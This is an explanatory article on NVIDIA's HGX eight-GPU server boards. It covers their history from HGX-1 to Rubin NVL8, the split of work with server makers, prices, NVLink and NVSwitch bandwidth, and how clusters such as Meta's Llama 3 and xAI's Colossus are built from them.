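# NVIDIA HGX server platforms, from HGX-1 and HGX-2 to HGX H100, B200 and Rubin NVL8

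## What is an HGX platform, who builds the server around it, and what does it cost?

HGX is a line of circuit boards from the American chip designer NVIDIA. Each current board holds eight GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, and the chips that link them. NVIDIA sells the boards to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Quanta, which build servers around them to sell to cloud companies and other data center owners. The line began with HGX-1 in 2017, and a sixteen-GPU version, HGX-2, followed in 2018. NVIDIA now offers HGX B200, HGX B300 and HGX Rubin NVL8, each named after the GPU it carries.

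News reports and price lists often use "eight-GPU server" instead of the product name. That can mean a server maker's machine or NVIDIA's own, and sellers sometimes use similar words for the bare board. Prices for the three differ by tens of thousands of dollars.

### The parts

A GPU does many calculations in parallel. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the production cost of a B200 at about $6,400, of which the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, accounts for less than 15%. The biggest item, at $2,900, is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed close to the logic die to keep it supplied with data. The B200 has 192 GB of it, compared with 80 GB in the previous generation's H100.

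NVIDIA sells the GPU and its memory as an SXM module, which mounts directly on a circuit board called the baseboard instead of plugging into a slot as a card. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct high-speed connection between GPUs. NVSwitch is a chip that joins NVLink connections so that every GPU can reach every other at full speed.

To work as a computer, a baseboard with eight GPU modules also needs ordinary processors (CPUs) to run an operating system and hand work to the GPUs, main memory, disks, power supplies, a case and a cooling system that can remove a lot of heat. A company other than NVIDIA usually provides these parts.

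### Who builds what

In May 2018, NVIDIA explained how it would divide the work on HGX-2 servers with manufacturers. In the data sheet, it promised to supply them with baseboards, design guidelines and early access to its GPU technology (NVIDIA, 2018). A manufacturer could build a server with one baseboard of eight V100 GPUs or join two for sixteen. NVIDIA's *HGX-2 Fuses HPC and AI Computing Architectures* explains that the manufacturer was responsible for the mechanical design, power and cooling.

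The reason was that cloud companies did not agree on what a server should look like. Some wanted the cables at the front, where technicians could reach them, and others wanted them at the back. Some powered a whole rack from one busbar (a shared metal conductor), while others wanted a power supply in each server. NVIDIA also recommended putting the CPUs in a separate unit, joined to the GPUs by cable, so that an owner could replace one without the other, since new CPUs and GPUs are released on different schedules. A customer whose scientific software relied heavily on CPUs could attach two CPU units to one HGX-2 and run it as two independent servers.

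That is the seller's account of what its customers wanted, but independent reporting from a year earlier agrees with it. Microsoft and Facebook each presented an eight-GPU box in March 2017, and Feldman (2017), in *Microsoft, Facebook Build Dualing Open Standard GPU Servers for Cloud*, wrote that the GPUs had their own chassis so that a cloud company could combine CPUs and GPUs in any ratio.

NVIDIA also had a commercial reason. *NVIDIA Brings HPC and AI Under Single Platform with HGX-2* (Feldman, 2018) pointed out that the company was not really in the server business and could not build as many machines as it hoped. Other manufacturers had the capacity, and every server they sold contained NVIDIA's GPUs and switches. The data sheet lists eight partners. Lenovo, QCT, Supermicro and Wiwynn planned to deliver HGX-2 servers later in 2018, while Foxconn, Inventec, Quanta and Wistron were designing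 systems for some of the largest cloud data centers.

NVIDIA also builds some complete servers itself, under the name DGX. In March 2018 it launched the DGX-2, a finished sixteen-GPU server, at $399,000. In May it announced HGX-2, the design inside the DGX-2, for other companies to build on. Feldman expected those companies' servers to reach volumes and prices that the DGX-2 could not.

NVIDIA still chooses everything in a DGX. Its specification for the current DGX B300 lists 2 TB of main memory as standard, eight 3.84 TB drives for cached data, and NVIDIA's own version of the Ubuntu operating system. With HGX, the server maker chooses what goes around the board.

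### HGX-1 and its two launch dates

Unlike later HGX platforms, HGX-1 was a chassis design that anyone could copy. NVIDIA and Microsoft unveiled the open-source design on March 8, 2017, as part of Project Olympus, Microsoft's set of open designs for cloud servers (NVIDIA, 2017). NVIDIA compared its role to that of ATX, the standard for PC motherboards. Microsoft described a chassis for eight of NVIDIA's Pascal-generation GPUs, which it had developed with NVIDIA and the manufacturer Ingrasys. At that week's Open Compute summit, NVIDIA said that every cloud vendor now wanted to know how to get ready for AI, according to DatacenterDynamics.

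The chassis also worked with AMD's GPUs and Intel's machine-learning accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Announces Partnership To Accelerate Machine Learning-Optimized Server Deployment*. By HGX-2, the common element was NVIDIA's board inside the chassis rather than the chassis itself.

HGX-1 launched on March 8, 2017, but NVIDIA's later press release for HGX-2, carried by TMCnet (2018), places the launch at Computex 2017, the Taipei trade fair that opened at the end of May. On May 30, NVIDIA launched the HGX Partner Program in Taipei (NVIDIA, 2017). The program gave Foxconn, Inventec, Quanta and Wistron early access to the reference design and help from NVIDIA's engineers. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the HGX-1 design had been released earlier that year. The mistake in the press release is understandable because "HGX" has since come to mean mostly this arrangement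 with manufacturers.

### What HGX B300 took away from the server maker

For several generations, server makers could rely on the boundary between NVIDIA's baseboard and their own hardware staying the same. NVIDIA designed the baseboard for the B100, an early Blackwell GPU, to fit into existing HGX H100 servers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, the B100 therefore had to run at lower power and clock speeds to suit those servers' cooling.

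HGX B300 moved the network adapters, which connect the GPUs in one server to those in others, onto the baseboard. In the layout that NVIDIA recommended for HGX-2, the adapters sat near the GPUs but not on the baseboard. NVIDIA's *Components*, part of its reference design for business customers, specifies eight ConnectX-8 adapters on the HGX B300 baseboard, one for each GPU. A document from the server maker Supermicro (2026) likewise describes a B300 server with eight network ports on its front for the "integrated" adapters.

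ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different* explains that the ConnectX-8 also replaces chips that server makers used to buy from companies such as Broadcom and Astera Labs, because it contains a switch for PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and the devices around it. (NVL16 was an earlier name for the same board, which counted the two compute dies in each of its eight GPUs.) The network connectors now sit on the board, often at the far end from the face of the chassis where the cables come out, so server makers had to redesign their trays and add cabling between the two. Customers also have less choice, because HGX B300 comes with NVIDIA's adapters for traffic between GPUs, and buyers can choose a supplier only for the connections to storage and the outside world.

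Server makers still have plenty of engineering to do. Supermicro puts the same board into an air-cooled server eight rack units (about 36 cm) high and a liquid-cooled server about 10 cm high. Supermicro's *SuperCluster B300 2OU Systems* describes racks that hold up to 144 GPUs in the liquid-cooled servers, which draw their power from a busbar. The servers in Supermicro's *SuperCluster B300 Front IO* (2025) each have six power supplies instead, so the disagreement of 2018 continues. The maker also chooses how much main memory to install, up to 8 TB in some models. To certify a server, however, NVIDIA requires at least 2 TB of memory, 48 cores in each CPU, and one of its BlueField-3 cards to handle storage and outside traffic.

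With Rubin NVL8, a buyer can leave even more of the server's design to NVIDIA. One version uses an x86 host, the type Intel and AMD make, and the server maker chooses the processor and memory. The other comes with NVIDIA's own Vera CPU and 1.5 TB of memory, and NVIDIA specifies both.

### What the 2023 prices referred to

Two figures for an eight-GPU H100 machine in 2023, $195,000 and $270,000, are almost certainly prices for different things, not the ends of a price range.

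The higher figure comes from *AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which puts NVIDIA's selling price for a complete DGX H100 at around $270,000. Almost $190,000 of that was gross profit, before research and other operating expenses. The lower figure appears to cover only the baseboard, one item in the same cost breakdown. Others working from the breakdown start with a total of $269,010, subtract $42,000 as NVIDIA's markup on the finished server, and count $195,000 for the eight GPUs and their switch hardware. The $195,000 includes NVIDIA's markup on the board.

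That leaves about $32,000, roughly an eighth of the price, for everything a server maker would otherwise have supplied: CPUs, memory, disks, network cards, case and assembly. On these numbers, NVIDIA gives up little by leaving complete servers to others. Without the $42,000, its gross profit would still be about $148,000, nearly all of it presumably from the baseboard.

### Prices in 2026

NVIDIA publishes no list prices for its data-center GPUs and sells mostly through server makers and cloud partners, so prices for HGX servers have to be taken from recent quotes. The fullest recent survey, Laurent's *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026), comes from a consultancy and relies largely on sellers' own price guides. It gives the same range, $250,000 to $320,000, for an H100 "server" in one place and an H100 "board" in another, so its figures need careful reading.

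"Server" is the more likely reading, because bare H100 boards sell for less. The reseller Direct Macro asks $215,000 for one in its *Complete Guide of NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard for Mining & AI Workloads*. TRG Datacenters' *NVIDIA H100 Price* gives a starting price of $216,000, which is eight times its price for a single GPU.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running language models on very cheap old GPUs, reports an actual quotation for a modern machine used as a comparison: $600,000 from the British seller Scan for a complete B200 system. This is well above Laurent's range for a B200 server, but it includes networking hardware, which may account for much of the gap.

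| What the buyer gets | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-2, 16 V100 GPUs | $399,000 | 2018 | Feldman |
| DGX H100 | about $270,000 | 2023 | Patel and Wong |
| HGX H100 baseboard only | $215,000 | 2026 | Direct Macro |
| H100 server | $250,000–320,000 | 2026 | Laurent |
| H200 server | $320,000–420,000 | 2026 | Laurent |
| B200 server | $400,000–500,000 | 2026 | Laurent |
| DGX B200 | about $515,000 | 2026 | Laurent |
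| B200 system with networking | $600,000 | 2026 | *DumpsterCluster* |

Two newer GPU generations are on sale, but IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025, revised October 2026) reports that purchase prices for new H100 hardware have held. Used modules, however, sell for as little as $6,000 to $15,000 each, according to one guide in Laurent's survey.

B300 servers are the hardest to price. US estimates run from $500,000 to $1.2 million, while Laurent gives $300,000 to $350,000 for a DGX B300. His figure is hard to believe because it is below his own range for the older B200 server. He also reports a price of about $53,000 for a single B300, which makes about $424,000 for eight, excluding the rest of the server.

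Those single-GPU prices allow a rough check. In one H100 cost breakdown that Laurent cites, $200,000 of GPUs needed $50,000 of supporting hardware, making the total 1.25 times the GPU cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives higher ratios for three older generations, between 1.54 and 1.69, based on the prices of DGX servers and single GPUs near their release. Applying these ratios to $424,000 of GPUs gives a B300 server price between about $530,000 and $720,000. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts Chinese offers of up to $3.4 million at five to six times US prices, which implies a similar US price of about $570,000 to $680,000.

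So $500,000 is plausible for a modest configuration from a seller with good terms. Configuration alone can change the price a lot, since one buyer may take the minimum 2 TB of main memory and another 8 TB with more storage. A price of $1.2 million is harder to reach with only eight GPUs and a host, so it probably includes cluster networking, a support contract, or a premium for stock that is ready to ship. Without a list price to compare against, a buyer cannot easily tell which.

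## How do the GPUs on a baseboard exchange data, and what did each generation change?

When several GPUs train a model together, each one processes a different share of the training data and works out its own changes to the model. An operation called all-reduce then adds up the changes from every GPU and gives each GPU the total. Training repeats this operation constantly, so slow connections between GPUs can add a lot to the training time.

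A common method is to arrange the GPUs in a ring. Suppose each of eight GPUs holds 10 GB of results, divided into eight chunks of 1.25 GB. In each of the first seven steps, every GPU passes one chunk to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it. Each GPU then has the finished total for one chunk, and the GPUs pass the finished chunks around in seven more steps. In total, each GPU sends 14 chunks, or 17.5 GB. All eight send at the same time, so the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole exchange.

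### HGX-1 and the hybrid cube mesh

HGX-1 launched with eight P100 GPUs, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia Brings AI to the Cloud with the HGX-1 Hyperscale GPU Accelerator* (2017), and the V100 soon followed. HGX-1 had no NVSwitches; its NVLinks ran directly between GPUs in a layout NVIDIA called a hybrid cube mesh. *NVIDIA Amps Up AI Cloud Strategy with ODM Partnerships* (Feldman, 2017) lists NVIDIA's DGX-1 server as an example of the same architecture, so tests of the DGX-1 also apply to HGX-1.

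A V100 has six NVLinks. Each carries 50 GB/s, or 25 GB/s in each direction, because NVIDIA normally adds the two directions together. Six links cannot connect a GPU directly to seven others, so the mesh divided the GPUs into two groups of four. Each GPU connected directly to the other three in its group and to one in the other group, with a second link on two of these four connections. Its direct route to the remaining three GPUs was PCIe, which offers only 32 GB/s and also carries the CPUs' traffic.

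NVIDIA lists the mesh's bisection bandwidth, the data rate between two equal halves of the GPUs, as 300 GB/s. This total for the whole server equals the bandwidth of six links.

All eight GPUs could still form a ring using only NVLink, but a smaller group sometimes could not. Jobs often run on smaller groups when cloud customers share a server. *Blink* (2019), a paper on software for moving data between GPUs, counted 46 connection patterns on a V100 DGX-1, depending on how many GPUs a job received and which ones. In one example, a job received GPUs 1, 4, 5 and 6. GPU 1 had a direct link to only one of the other three, so the four could not form a ring over NVLink, and NVIDIA's communication library used PCIe instead.

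*Blink* used branching routes instead of rings. When one GPU sent the same data to the others, this was up to six times as fast as NVIDIA's library, and about twice as fast on average. These results come from a paper promoting the method, but the size of the gap suggests that the uneven links were hard to use well. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019), which tested six multi-GPU systems, also concluded that which GPUs an application used could considerably affect its speed.

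### HGX-2, port by port

HGX-2 put switches between the GPUs. Each of its two baseboards has eight V100s and six NVSwitches, and each V100 has one link to every switch on its board. A GPU spreads the data it sends to another GPU over all six links, so any pair can use the full 300 GB/s. Transfers do not slow one another down unless they go to the same GPU.

An NVSwitch has 18 ports. Eight go to the GPUs on its own board and eight to the matching switch on the other board, which leaves two unused. With six pairs of switches, 48 links join the boards:

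48 links × 50 GB/s = 2,400 GB/s

That is eight times the bisection bandwidth of HGX-1, with twice as many GPUs. In a test by NVIDIA's engineers, the GPUs reached 1,980 GB/s when each read data from a GPU on the other board. According to *NVSwitch and DGX-2* (Ishii, Foley and colleagues, 2018), this matches the expected efficiency of 80%, and packet overhead takes up the rest of the capacity.

The Next Platform's *Inside Nvidia’s NVSwitch GPU Interconnect* pointed out that six switches would be enough, since each has enough ports for all sixteen GPUs. With the twelve switches used, the two boards can be identical, and the cards between them need no switches of their own. Ishii and colleagues wrote that this symmetry made the machine easier to package and manufacture.

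The main benefit for programmers was that they no longer had to plan around which GPUs were directly linked. They could also more easily split one large model across several GPUs, which can require much more communication than giving each GPU a full copy. A cloud company could divide the server among customers by turning off the links between different customers' GPUs, and each customer's GPUs kept their full speed.

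### NVIDIA's test of two HGX-1 nodes against one HGX-2

To measure the benefit, NVIDIA compared a DGX-2 with two DGX-1 servers, with 16 V100s on each side. The two DGX-1s exchanged data over four 100 Gb/s network connections.

| Workload | Speed-up with HGX-2 design |
|---|---|
| Particle physics simulation (MILC) | 2× |
| Part of a weather model (ECMWF) | 2.4× |
| Recommendation model | 2× |
| Language model with 128 "experts" | 2.7× |

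Part of the language model was made up of 128 separate neural networks spread over the GPUs, so every GPU constantly had to send data to every other. All-reduce on its own ran three to eight times as fast on the DGX-2, depending on the amount of data.

NVIDIA ran the comparison to promote its own product, and Ishii and colleagues called the four workloads "target apps". All four communicate heavily, so programs whose GPUs exchange little data would gain less. The test is also weak evidence of how NVSwitch compares with the cube mesh within one server. Four 100 Gb/s connections provide 100 GB/s in both directions combined, one twenty-fourth of the bandwidth between HGX-2's boards, and that bottleneck probably explains much of the result.

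Even so, it is a better guide than the claim in NVIDIA's data sheet that HGX-2 made AI training ten times faster in six months. In that comparison, the time to train a translation model fell from 15 days to 1.5, but the newer machine had twice as many GPUs and newer software.

### Why the standard server went back to eight

HGX A100, from 2020, normally had eight GPUs, but the August 2020 data sheet also lists versions with four and sixteen (NVIDIA, 2020). An October 2020 software guide describes how two eight-GPU baseboards could form a single sixteen-GPU server (NVIDIA, 2020). HGX-2 also combined two eight-GPU baseboards, so neither system needed a larger baseboard to reach sixteen GPUs. For HGX H100, NVIDIA announced four-GPU and eight-GPU boards.

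One likely reason is that a single A100 board could do much of what a full HGX-2 did. Each A100 had twelve links, two to each of the board's six switches, which gave it 600 GB/s. Eight A100s therefore had the same bisection bandwidth as sixteen V100s, 2.4 TB/s, and slightly more computing power for AI, though less memory (320 GB against 512 GB).

Power was probably another factor. The whole DGX-2 drew up to 10 kW, while sixteen H100s at 700 watts each would draw 11.2 kW before counting the CPUs, switches or fans.

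The four-GPU boards need no switches because each GPU connects directly to the other three. An A100 can divide its twelve links evenly among them, which gives each pair 200 GB/s. Each pair of H100s gets 300 GB/s.

### HGX H100: adding inside the switch

HGX H100 (2022) raised the NVLink speed to 900 GB/s per GPU and needed only four switches, because each had 64 ports. NVIDIA puts the board's bisection bandwidth at 3.6 TB/s.

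In earlier servers, GPUs exchanged partial results and added them up themselves. H100s can also send their partial results to the switches, which add them and send back the totals, using a technology NVIDIA calls SHARP. By NVIDIA's count, this cuts the read and write operations at each GPU's connection during an all-reduce among N GPUs from 4N to 2N + 2, or from 32 to 18 for eight GPUs.

This nearly halves the traffic, and the links are 1.5 times as fast as the A100's. Together, the two changes account for the threefold increase in effective all-reduce bandwidth that NVIDIA reports. The GPUs also have more time for other calculations.

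NVIDIA also planned to extend NVLink beyond the server, in a design it called NVLink Network. A special version of the HGX H100 board would connect by cable to external NVLink switches, joining up to 32 servers, or 256 GPUs. To limit cost and complexity, only half of each server's NVLink bandwidth would leave the server, giving 57.6 TB/s between the two halves of the full system. GPUs inside a server share one set of memory addresses, but each server would keep its own set, and software would set up connections between servers as needed.

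In March 2022, NVIDIA wrote that the system was not yet available with H100s and that it would announce availability later (NVIDIA, 2022). The system does not seem to have become a lasting part of the HGX line. NVIDIA's current specifications list only single eight-GPU boards, and the company now sells larger NVLink domains as complete racks, such as the 72-GPU NVL72.

### From H200 to Rubin NVL8

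HGX H200 kept the H100's links and switches and added memory. HGX B200 doubled the NVLink speed to 1.8 TB/s per GPU and used just two switches, according to NVIDIA's guide to the DGX B200. HGX B300 kept the same NVLink speed and number of switches, added memory, and doubled the speed of the network adapters.

The HGX B300 is also much slower than the HGX B200 at the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations use. NVIDIA lists 10 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) for the B300 and 296 for the B200.

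HGX Rubin NVL8 doubles the NVLink speed again, to 3.6 TB/s per GPU. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, which it can read at 22 TB/s. According to NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, the company's DGX version has four switches and draws about 24 kW, compared with 14.5 kW for the DGX B300. NVIDIA offers the DGX version only with liquid cooling. NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet still labels the Rubin specifications preliminary.

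| Platform | Year | GPUs | Total GPU memory | NVSwitches | NVLink per GPU | Bisection bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX-1 (V100 version) | 2017 | 8 | 256 GB | none | 300 GB/s | 0.3 TB/s |
| HGX-2 | 2018 | 16 | 512 GB | 12 | 300 GB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| HGX A100 | 2020 | 8 | 320 GB | 6 | 600 GB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| HGX H100 | 2022 | 8 | 640 GB | 4 | 900 GB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| HGX H200 | 2023 | 8 | 1.1 TB | 4 | 900 GB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
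| HGX B200 | 2024 | 8 | 1.4 TB | 2 | 1.8 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s |
| HGX B300 | 2025 | 8 | 2.1–2.3 TB | 2 | 1.8 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 2026 | 8 | 2.3 TB | 4 | 3.6 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s |

Years are when each platform was announced. The bisection figures from H200 onward are calculated from the speed per GPU, with four GPUs on one side each exchanging data at full speed with the other side. The switch count for Rubin is from the DGX version. For B300, NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB of memory on its HGX page and 2.3 TB for the DGX.

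The 16 in the B300's old name, HGX B300 NVL16, refers to compute dies, whereas the 8 in Rubin NVL8 refers to whole GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025) used the old name at launch, and in early 2026 an NVIDIA page still used it above a table listing eight GPU modules.

### Bandwidth totals and petaflops

NVIDIA's "total NVLink bandwidth" is the sum of the bandwidths of all the GPUs on the baseboard. For HGX B200, eight GPUs at 1.8 TB/s each give 14.4 TB/s. This sum counts every transfer twice, once as it leaves one GPU and again as it reaches another. The bisection bandwidth, which is the bandwidth between one half of the GPUs and the other, is 7.2 TB/s, half the total. Rubin NVL8 has a total of 28.8 TB/s and a bisection bandwidth of 14.4 TB/s.

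NVIDIA's data sheets also use "aggregate" for two different measures. The "aggregate speed" of 2.4 TB/s in the HGX-2 data sheet is the bisection bandwidth, while the "total aggregate bandwidth" of 4.8 TB/s in the HGX A100 data sheet is the sum across eight GPUs. Both platforms have the same bisection bandwidth, although the second figure is twice the first.

Petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) are even easier to misread. GPUs calculate faster with less precise numbers, so a 4-bit figure is much higher than a 16-bit one. NVIDIA also often assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros when a model has them in a suitable pattern. "Dense" figures exclude this doubling.

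Early in 2026, NVIDIA advertised Rubin NVL8 as having 5.5 times the 4-bit performance of HGX B200. That ratio matches Rubin's sparse figure (400 petaflops) divided by the B200's dense figure (72 petaflops). If both figures are sparse, the ratio is 2.8. For dense 16-bit calculations, it is only about 1.8 (32 petaflops compared with 18). NVIDIA's projection that Rubin NVL8 will produce ten times as much AI output as HGX B200 also uses sparse calculations for Rubin and dense ones for the B200.

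### How long an all-reduce takes

The speed in one direction is what matters for the ring all-reduce described earlier, because each GPU sends and receives at the same time. It is half the NVLink figure in the table. Under ideal conditions, the time is the 17.5 GB that each GPU sends, divided by that speed:

| Connection | Speed each way | Time for the 10 GB all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 GB/s | 39 ms |
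| B200 NVLink | 900 GB/s | 19 ms |
| Rubin NVLink | 1,800 GB/s | 10 ms |
| 400 Gb/s network link | 50 GB/s | 350 ms |

Real transfers take longer because of packet overhead and delays at each step. If H100s lost a fifth of their bandwidth to overhead, as the V100s did in NVIDIA's HGX-2 test, the 39 ms transfer would take about 49 ms. Transfers take less time if the switches do the addition. By NVIDIA's count of operations, each GPU would then send about nine chunks instead of fourteen, which would take an H100 about 25 ms under ideal conditions.

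The network figure is for one 400 Gb/s adapter per GPU, as in the DGX H100 and DGX B200. Each adapter's link carries 50 GB/s each way. The same all-reduce takes nine times as long over that link as over an H100's NVLink, and 18 times as long as over a B200's. With the B300's faster adapters, it would take 175 ms, about nine times as long as over the board's own NVLink.

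## Why were AI clusters built from eight-GPU servers, and does that still hold in 2026?

Training a large AI model takes far more than eight GPUs, so companies connect many servers, called nodes, into a cluster. GPUs in the same node exchange data over NVLink, which for H100s is about nine times as fast as the Ethernet or InfiniBand (a network common in supercomputers) used between nodes. A standard HGX board could join at most eight GPUs at full NVLink speed, so engineers kept the heaviest traffic within groups of eight. By 2026 the largest buyers had mostly moved to racks in which 72 GPUs share NVLink, but NVIDIA still sells HGX servers and designs clusters around them.

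### From one server to a thousand GPUs

NVIDIA calls its reference design for clusters of HGX B300 servers the HGX AI Factory. It describes each server as "2-8-9-800", meaning two CPUs, eight GPUs, nine network adapters (one for each GPU and one for other traffic) and 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth per GPU.

The building block of a cluster is a group of four servers, or 32 GPUs. The number of ports on a switch determines the size of the group, and NVIDIA uses the same size for HGX H100, H200 and B200. NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture* gives layouts for 32, 64 and 128 servers, so the largest has 1,024 GPUs. A cluster of 32 servers needs eight leaf switches, which connect to the servers, and four spine switches, which connect the leaf switches to one another. The number of switches grows in proportion to the number of servers, so a cluster of 128 servers needs 32 leaf switches and 16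 spine switches.

These networks are "rail-optimized". *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes an H100 version in which the first GPU in each of 32 servers connects to one leaf switch, the second GPU in each server to another, and so on. During training, all eight GPUs in a server tend to send data at the same moment. If they shared a switch, their data would often congest the links to the rest of the network. Patel and Nishball, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that putting one shared switch in each rack would cut the cost of the network between GPUs by about 35%, but would hurt its performance a lot.

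### Splitting one model across the cluster

Meta's Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, shows how engineers fit a model to these nodes. In the main stage of training, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta divided the work in three ways:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits the calculations inside each layer among eight GPUs, which have to combine their results several times per layer.
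- **Pipeline parallelism** gives different layers to 16 groups of GPUs, and each group passes its results to the next.
- **Data parallelism** gives different training text to 128 sets of GPUs, which combine the changes they work out for the model.

Multiplying these gives 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Meta kept tensor parallelism within a server because tensor parallelism needs the most bandwidth and the shortest delays. Data parallelism could run across the wider network because GPUs can fetch weights in advance while they calculate.

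In a rough calculation for Llama 3 405B, each token (a word or part of a word) is represented as 16,384 numbers, and most training sequences had 8,192 tokens. At two bytes per number, one layer's results for one sequence take up 268 MB. A ring all-reduce of that amount among eight GPUs takes about 1 ms over an H100's NVLink and 9 ms over a 400 Gb/s adapter. The longer delay would recur in each of the model's 126 layers.

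Splitting each layer among all eight GPUs is not always best. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) trained the older GPT-3 175B on 128 H100s and split each layer among only four GPUs. Splitting it among eight would have left each GPU with pieces too small to process efficiently.

### Two large H100 clusters

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in 2,048 servers. It calls the server Grand Teton but probably built it around the HGX H100 board, which has the same eight 700-watt H100s joined by NVLink. Each rack held two servers and one switch. A group of 192 racks had 3,072 GPUs that could communicate at full network speed, and eight groups made up a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. Between groups, the network had a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to send at full speed.

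Meta therefore used the shared-switch layout that Patel and Nishball advise against. To avoid congestion, its software split the traffic between two GPUs into 16 streams and spread them over different routes. Meta reported performance equivalent to that of its InfiniBand clusters, so a company with enough engineers can apparently make the cheaper layout work.

Over 54 days of training, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 had these causes:

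| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts, such as adapters, disks and power supplies | 21 | 5% |
| Other or unknown | 9 | 2% |

These shares come from Meta's counts. Meta's own table gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which does not match 148 out of 419.

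Unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours, although a single GPU would cause one only about once in nine years. The GPUs worked in step, so one failure could force the whole job to restart. Automation handled nearly all of the restarts, and Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The parts that a server maker adds around the GPUs caused few of the interruptions.

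Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis in 2024, was several times larger. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* describes 100,000 H100s in liquid-cooled Supermicro servers, with eight servers, or 64 GPUs, in each rack. Each group of eight racks held 512 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* identifies the servers as HGX H100 and reports more than 1,500 GPU racks, which is consistent with 100,000 GPUs at 64 per rack.

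Construction took 122 days, according to ServeTheHome. Identical racks presumably helped, because crews could repeat the same installation. Technicians could also disconnect the cooling pipes and slide out a server's trays without removing the server from the rack. Supermicro sponsored the tour, so ServeTheHome's praise for Supermicro's design deserves some caution, but the layout is easy to check against other reports.

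### How DeepSeek designed a model around the node

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s on the H100, so DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training.

DeepSeek-V3, like the language model in NVIDIA's HGX-2 test, is a mixture-of-experts model, with its experts spread over many GPUs. Each token passes through only a few experts, so it uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but it has to reach the GPUs that hold those experts.

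Zhao and colleagues explain their solution, node-limited routing, with an example of eight nodes and 64 GPUs:

1. They divide a layer's 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and put one group on each node, with four experts per GPU.
2. The model chooses eight experts for each token, but they can be on no more than four nodes. (Every token also goes to one shared expert.)
3. The GPU holding the token sends one copy over the network to each chosen node, even if several of the chosen experts are there.
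4. Inside the node, the token travels over NVLink to the GPUs that hold those experts.

If sending a token once over the network takes time *t*, sending it to one expert on each of eight nodes would take 8*t*. The four-node limit cuts this to at most 4*t*.

The method works because NVLink is faster than the network, even on an H800. Zhao and colleagues measured about 160 GB/s in each direction over NVLink and assumed 40 GB/s for each network adapter. At those speeds, sending eight copies over NVLink takes half as long as sending four over the network.

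The limit sometimes prevents the model from using the eight experts it would otherwise have used, and it makes the software more complicated. During training, up to 20 of each GPU's processing units handled communication instead of the model's calculations. When DeepSeek ran the model for users, it sent traffic between experts through the network adapters alone, to leave the GPUs free for calculation.

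### What a cluster costs

Servers account for most of a cluster's cost. In October 2024, Patel and Nishball estimated that a 1,024-GPU H100 cluster built to NVIDIA's design would cost about $41 million, or about $318,000 per server, excluding storage. Of that $318,000, the server itself cost $270,000, and the network and other cluster equipment cost the remaining $48,000, or 15%.

They thought a small cloud company could get this down to $283,000 per server by buying a cheaper CPU, installing 1 TB of main memory instead of 2 TB, leaving out NVIDIA's BlueField-3 cards and using fewer switches. NVIDIA's certification requirements for B300 servers rule out some of these savings.

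By August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that a very large cloud company paid about $190,000 for the server and $250,000 in total, including storage. The server accounted for 76% of that total, compared with 85% in the earlier estimate. The two estimates cover different buyers and equipment, so they do not show that networks became more expensive.

The server is also a convenient unit to rent out. Cloud companies normally give each H100 server to one customer at a time, and if it breaks they can move the customer to a spare. Most clusters that smaller GPU cloud companies were building in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. Up to that size, the cost rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, so a company could start with 32 servers for roughly a quarter of the price of 128.

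### Power and cooling

NVIDIA rates its DGX H100 at up to 10.2 kW, the DGX B300 at 14.5 kW and the DGX Rubin NVL8 at about 24 kW. A rack with 40 kW available could hold three DGX H100s, two DGX B300s or one DGX Rubin NVL8. Power may also explain why Meta put two servers in a rack and xAI put eight. At the DGX H100's rating, those racks would need about 20 kW and 80 kW respectively.

Eight-GPU servers are useful in older data centers because an owner can put fewer of them in each rack. NVIDIA's HGX AI Factory design is air-cooled, so a B300 cluster built to it does not need liquid-cooling pipes. NVIDIA's own Rubin NVL8 server needs liquid cooling, which removes one of the usual reasons to prefer an eight-GPU server.

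Power swings are another problem for very large clusters, whichever servers they use. Meta found that when thousands of GPUs paused or restarted together, the data center's power use could fall or jump by tens of megawatts.

### The case for NVL72 and the case for HGX

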